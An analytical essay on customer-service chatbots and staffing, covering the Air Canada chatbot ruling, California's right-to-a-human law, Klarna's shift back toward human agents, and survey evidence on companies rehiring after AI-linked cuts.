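Customers can also come to like a machine they first avoided. When Citibank put cash machines in its branches in 1977, a *New York Times* reporter visited one in Queens and found that most customers would rather queue for a few moments than try them. Oks, who quotes the report, says this wariness was temporary.

The cash machine had several advantages that a chatbot often lacks. Customers could count the notes on the spot, and the worst likely errors were a wrong sum or a swallowed card. During opening hours, a teller nearby could fix either. The machine also worked at night, when the alternative was no service, so even people who preferred tellers had a reason to try it.

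If customers can check an automated service's results at once, its mistakes do little harm and a person is easy to reach, they learn to trust the service by using it. A chatbot that tracks parcels can meet all of these conditions. When a chatbot explains who qualifies for a refund, customers cannot check the answer at once, and a mistake is often expensive because they may spend hundreds of dollars before finding out that the answer was wrong.

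### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay the refund.

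The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which treated it as negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). To win, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website.

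Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on its site. Rivers replied that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference between the fares, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is limited as a precedent because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected the airline. But *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes a similar 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false AI answers and rejected the defence that users know not to trust them blindly.

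One bereaved passenger's refund is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 1,000 passengers had relied on such an answer and claimed, the damages would have been about $650,000. A company can reduce the risk by having staff check the chatbot's answers, which adds to the work left for people, or by making the chatbot quote the policy page word for word.

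### The right to reach a person

Moffatt could at least write to an employee. Some customers can't reach one, and lawmakers have begun to give them the right to do so. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026), a consumer advocate's overview, describes states passing such laws without a federal equivalent. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), though that count covers chatbots of every kind.

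California's Right to Human Customer Service Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Faisal (2026), in *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, explains that it applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that offer Californians a customer service chatbot by telephone or online. These companies may not present the chatbot as a human. When a customer asks for a person, the company must try to provide one within 15 minutes or else arrange a callback within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) also describes the duty as one to try, so a company that genuinely tries and fails may not have broken the law.

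A right like this sets a minimum for human work that the company cannot lower by buying better software:

minimum staff hours = enquiries × share of customers who ask for a person × time each takes

Suppose a company receives 100,000 enquiries a week, and a person needs 10 minutes for each.

| Share of customers who ask for a person | Staff hours a week | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 833 | 21 |
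| 20% | 3,333 | 83 |
| 50% | 8,333 | 208 |

The chatbot may resolve 95 per cent of enquiries, but if half the customers ask for a person, the company needs 208 staff instead of 21. Without California's law, it could hide the telephone number and keep most of those customers in the chat. The Long Beach self-checkout ordinance also sets a minimum number of staff, but it requires a fixed number of attendants per machine, while California's minimum depends on how many customers distrust the chatbot.

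Sixty requests an hour at 10 minutes each would keep ten people busy without a break, and meeting the 15-minute limit takes slightly more staff. By standard queueing formulas, about 15 per cent of customers would wait longer than 15 minutes with eleven people, and about 2 per cent with twelve. The callback option lets the company have fewer people at peak times and none at night by moving the work to the next business day.

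The law might increase the use of chatbots. Kagan and colleagues found that people were more willing to start with a chatbot when the wait for a person was shorter if the chatbot failed, and the law's 15-minute limit would shorten that wait where it is now long. But the law also lets customers ask for a person immediately, and those who have had a bad experience with a chatbot probably will.

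## Companies that replaced service staff with AI and hired again

California's law will require large companies to keep enough staff for customers who ask for a person. A few companies have already started hiring again without such a law, after announcing that AI had taken over their service work. The most often cited is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. Klarna recruited people while continuing to use its AI and giving it more work.

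### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. OpenAI's *Klarna* reports that the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and says it did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, returned with the same problem 25 per cent less often, and were as satisfied as those who dealt with people. These are Klarna's own figures, which OpenAI published as an advertisement.

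Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explains in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the 700 agents worked for outside firms that provided Klarna's customer service. Klarna had needed about 3,000 of these firms' agents on average and now needed a little over 2,000. He expected to save $40 million in 2024, the difference between the budget for those firms and what Klarna now planned to pay them.

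The chatbot took two-thirds of the chats but replaced only 23 per cent of the agents, so it clearly took the quick questions. Siemiatkowski's example of a common question was whether the customer had paid. If all 3,000 agents had worked on chats, each chat left to people would have taken about six and a half times as long as one the chatbot handled. Some agents presumably answered telephones, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

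The figure of 700 agents looks reasonable. It implies that each agent handled about 20 of these conversations an hour, which is possible for someone answering several short chats at once. Multiplying the 2.3 million conversations by 11 minutes each would have given a higher figure of 2,600 agents.

### What Klarna changed in 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which reprinted the interview, he wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. He had told CBS the same thing a year earlier, but he was now more willing to spend money on it.

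The evidence of what went wrong is thin. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers complained of generic answers and that Klarna's chatbot could not handle complicated questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person, but he praised it for not making things up. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him describing it as a filter in front of customer support. By his account, the chatbot escalated when it should have, so the quality of the support behind it is the likelier problem.

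Klarna says that customer satisfaction did not drop after it launched its chatbot and that the chatbot scores as well as its human agents. That comparison proves little, because the chatbot gets the easy questions while the agents get the customers whose problems it could not solve.

Klarna's recruitment drive began with two freelancers. The company planned to let such agents choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "still AI-first" and still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski wanted freelancers to eventually replace the few thousand agents who still worked for outside firms, while Klarna kept using the chatbot as before.

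These jobs also differ from the ones they replace. Fortune (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski wanted a different type of worker for more complex requests, and the pay seems to be higher. A saving of $40 million on 700 agents is about $57,000 each, or $27 an hour for a full-time year, so a freelancer on $41 an hour would cost Klarna about 50% more. This estimate is rough, since the $40 million may not cover a full year. Klarna would recover some of the difference by paying freelancers only for the hours they are logged in.

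### Klarna in 2026

Siemiatkowski disputed the headlines about a reversal. According to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, he said the chatbot was handling about 1.3 million errands a month in May 2025. That is well below the 2.3 million conversations it handled in its first month, but one errand may take several conversations. By November 2025, he said, the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million.

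In February 2026, Siemiatkowski described a two-level service in which AI answers the easy questions and people provide what he called a VIP experience. Klarna recruits some of these people from its keenest customers, who work part-time and remotely. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, quotes him saying that the recruits' satisfaction scores are "through the roof". He gave neither the scores nor the number of recruits. The interviewer objected that service agents often lack the training for VIP work, and he answered that customers already know the product.

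Klarna's customer service and operations costs have not fallen. They were $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2025), and $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million (Klarna, 2026).

The chatbot may have saved money even though Klarna's bill rose. If the $60 million is a yearly figure, the bill for the third quarter of 2025 would have been about $68 million without the chatbot. Klarna was also growing fast. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the value of purchases rose 18 per cent, while service and operations costs rose 14 per cent. But the number of active customers rose only 8 per cent, so the cost per customer rose about 5 per cent. The new human agents may or may not be the reason, because the accounts do not separate customer service from other operations.

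Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski still expects Klarna's own staff to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because 20 per cent leave each year. At that rate, Klarna would get there in two years if it replaced nobody, so it could replace about half of those who leave and still meet his forecast.

Klarna put more money into the remaining human work and moved some of it from contractors to freelancers, which does not count as rolling back automation under the definition used here.

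### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The clearest reversal of job cuts, though a smaller one, was at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot for incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising, that the bank was offering staff overtime and that team leaders were having to answer the phone. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal.

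In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It said that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to other work in the bank or leave. Those who kept their jobs had the same role in the same place, which is rare among these cases. The bank did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot.

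Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week did not justify cutting 45 jobs. That is about nine calls a day for each worker. If a call takes 8 minutes and staff are on calls 70 per cent of the time, ten people could handle all 2,000. The other 35 jobs could have been cut only if those workers had little else to do, and the overtime suggests they were busy.

### Drive-throughs

In 2021, McDonald's and IBM began testing a voice system for drive-through orders. In June 2024, McDonald's told its franchisees that it would switch the system off in all of the more than 100 restaurants that had it. Ivanova mentions an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets and an attempt to add bacon to ice cream.

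The rate of ordinary failures probably mattered more than the mistakes shown in videos. In 2021 the chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said that the system got about 85 per cent of orders right and that staff had to take about a fifth of them. A restaurant with 60 drive-through orders an hour would then need somebody to step in about every five minutes, so a worker would still have to wear the headset. The interruptions would also slow that worker's other tasks.

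Because the restaurants still needed someone to take orders, they did not have to rehire anyone when McDonald's withdrew the system, and staff went back to taking all the orders. McDonald's also said that it still expected voice ordering to have a place in its restaurants. Voice agents have improved a great deal since, as Sierra's tests show, and a figure of 85 per cent from 2021 is a poor guide to a system a chain could buy now.

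Taco Bell kept its AI system after the prank orders of 2025. Its head of technology, Dane Mathews, said then that staff might do better than the AI at very busy restaurants with long queues. Using staff there would limit the AI by place and hour, much as some shops keep self-checkout only where losses are low.

### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, is the best-known company that cut support jobs and has not visibly restored them. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. AI agents and people were each handling about half of customer conversations. The company said it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of others to departments such as sales.

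Salesforce sells the AI agents, so it had a reason to credit them with as much as possible. Klarna's chatbot handled two-thirds of chats and replaced 23 per cent of the labour, while Salesforce's agents handled half of conversations and supposedly allowed a 44 per cent cut. Agents usually take the easier conversations, so Salesforce's should have saved much less than half of the work. Either the technical questions Salesforce receives are unusually similar in difficulty, or some of the 4,000 jobs were cut for other reasons.

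In March, The Washington Times (2026) listed Salesforce among companies that had added undisclosed numbers of workers since late 2025, in redefined roles that help steer their AI services. The article gives no source for this. This work differs from answering support requests, and the article is not evidence that any of the 4,000 jobs came back.

### Who answered the surveys

Individual cases can't show how common rehiring is, and The Washington Times notes that nobody has a reliable national count for the United States. Most available figures come from advisory and recruitment firms, and they measure different things.

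Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. Headlines often report this forecast as a finding, but the survey published with it covered job cuts, not rehiring. Gartner asked 321 heads of customer service in autumn 2025 whether they had reduced the number of agents because of AI, and 20 per cent had. If the forecast is right and those leaders are typical, about one service department in ten will have cut staff and then rehired.

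In April 2026 Gartner published more results, apparently from the same 321 managers. Of these, 31 per cent said they had laid off staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. Another 63 per cent said they were letting numbers fall gradually as people left. That is hard to reconcile with February's statement that most had kept staffing steady, unless many meant reductions still to come. The most common change the managers reported was adding tasks to agents' jobs, at 85 per cent.

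Careerminds, which advises companies on layoffs, surveyed companies that had cut jobs because of AI. The Washington Times reports that roughly a third had refilled between 25 and 50 per cent of the roles, and another 35.6 per cent had refilled more than half. If the companies were all the same size, they refilled between 26 and 60 per cent of the cut jobs overall. One in three spent more on restaffing than the layoffs had saved.

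According to TechSpot, a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by the recruitment firm Robert Half found that 29 per cent of companies had rehired for exactly the roles they had eliminated. This is probably a share of the companies that had made cuts, because a 29 per cent share of all companies would be larger than the share that had made any AI cuts in Gartner's sample.

| Source | Who or what it covers | What it counts | Result |
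|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | A forecast | Companies hiring for similar work under another title | 50% by 2027 |
| Careerminds | Companies that had made AI layoffs | Share of the cut roles filled again | Over half of the roles at 35.6% of companies |
| Robert Half | 2,000 hiring managers | Companies refilling the same role | 29% |
| Forrester | Employers | Regret over AI layoffs | 55% |
| Visier | Personnel records of 2.4 million workers | Laid-off people returning to the same employer | About 5% |

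The figure in the last row is far below the others. Visier, which makes personnel software, used company records to count laid-off people who came back, whatever the reason for the layoff, while managers in the surveys answered questions about roles. A company can fill a role again without rehiring the person who lost it. Visier's low figure is more relevant to someone who has been laid off, although TechSpot notes that such rehiring has been rising.

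Companies may also answer "yes" in these surveys because of ordinary turnover. If a call centre cuts its staff from 1,000 to 800 because of AI, and 30 per cent of the remaining agents leave each year, it has to hire 240 people a year to stay at 800. Within a year it has hired more people for the same work than it cut, but it still has 200 fewer agents than before. A manager could truthfully tell Gartner or Robert Half that the company had rehired. The surveys would be much more useful if they recorded how many agents the company employed before the cut and how many it employs now.

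### Cuts credited to AI

The number of jobs that companies cut because of AI is as uncertain as the number that return. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a consulting firm that tracks layoffs, attributed nearly 55,000 cuts in 2025 directly to AI, or 4.5 per cent of about 1.2 million. This count depends on the reasons employers give, so it could be too high or too low. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming weak sales, but it also angers the public, as Klarna discovered in 2024. Kathy Ross of Gartner says that most recent cuts in customer service reflected the wider economy as well as automation.

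Three-quarters of the fall in Klarna's workforce from 7,000 to 3,000 happened before its chatbot could have had much effect. Customer Experience Dive nevertheless attributed the whole fall to AI in February 2026, and Klarna itself presents a 49 per cent fall since the end of 2022 as a result of AI and talent. Siemiatkowski told CBS in 2024 that about 800 of the departures were layoffs in 2022, after investors lost their enthusiasm for companies like his, and had nothing to do with AI. At the time of that interview, shortly after the chatbot's launch, Klarna had only about 4,000 employees. It had stopped hiring six months earlier because it expected AI to let it do more with fewer people, but at its usual rate of departures that accounts for about 450 people.

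The chatbot also could not have reduced Klarna's headcount directly, because the agents it replaced worked for outside firms. Siemiatkowski says that nobody lost a job, since those firms moved the agents to other clients. That may be true of many of them, but he is describing other companies' employees, and his claim conflicts with Leggett's account that Klarna laid off service staff with years of knowledge.

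### What happened to support workers' output

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, measured the effects of AI on support work more carefully than any of these surveys. It studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for an American business software company. The company gave them an AI tool that suggested replies and was trained on its best agents' conversations. Groups of agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

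Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The gain was about twice as large for the newest and least skilled agents, and those with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. This is probably because the tool's suggestions passed on what the best agents already knew.

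At that rate the company could answer the same number of enquiries with 13 per cent fewer agent hours. This saving is smaller than Klarna's 23 per cent, and the company would still have a person in every conversation. The study dates from 2020 and 2021, so a modern tool would probably save more.

The result helps beginners only as long as employers want to hire them. A tool that lets a newcomer work like a veteran also makes it easier to hire cheaply, and it improved the written English of agents abroad. Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse about half of AI layoffs, and that most companies would use the chance to move to cheaper labour offshore. The experiment gives some reason to believe the second prediction, since the tool made an offshore workforce more productive. The jobs could therefore return on better or worse terms. Klarna's freelancers work in Sweden and apparently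 earn more than the contractors cost, while a company that cares mainly about cost would hire in Manila.

Meanwhile, chatbots take the easy questions that beginners used to learn from. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, which include customer service. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations had fallen 13 per cent relative to others, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In August 2026, their paper *No Widespread Displacement* put the young workers' employment at 19 per cent below that of their peers.

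A gap of 19 per cent could arise without any layoffs, for example if the number of young people in exposed jobs stayed at 100 while the number of their peers rose from 100 to 123. The 2025 paper controlled for how well each employer was doing, so a company's overall decline can't explain the result. A slump that hit exposed work in particular, such as the end of the pandemic boom in software, could explain some of it. AI is still the better explanation for customer service, where the tasks that companies say they have automated are the ones new recruits used to do.

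Rehiring seems unlikely to close that gap. Klarna wants people who can handle complex requests, and TechSpot's summary suggests that companies that reverse course bring back experienced staff. But the chief executive of Metaintro, a job search engine, told The Washington Times that companies were reposting junior jobs like the ones they had cut six to twelve months before. Job postings don't always lead to hires, and young workers' employment was still well below their peers' in the figures published five months later.
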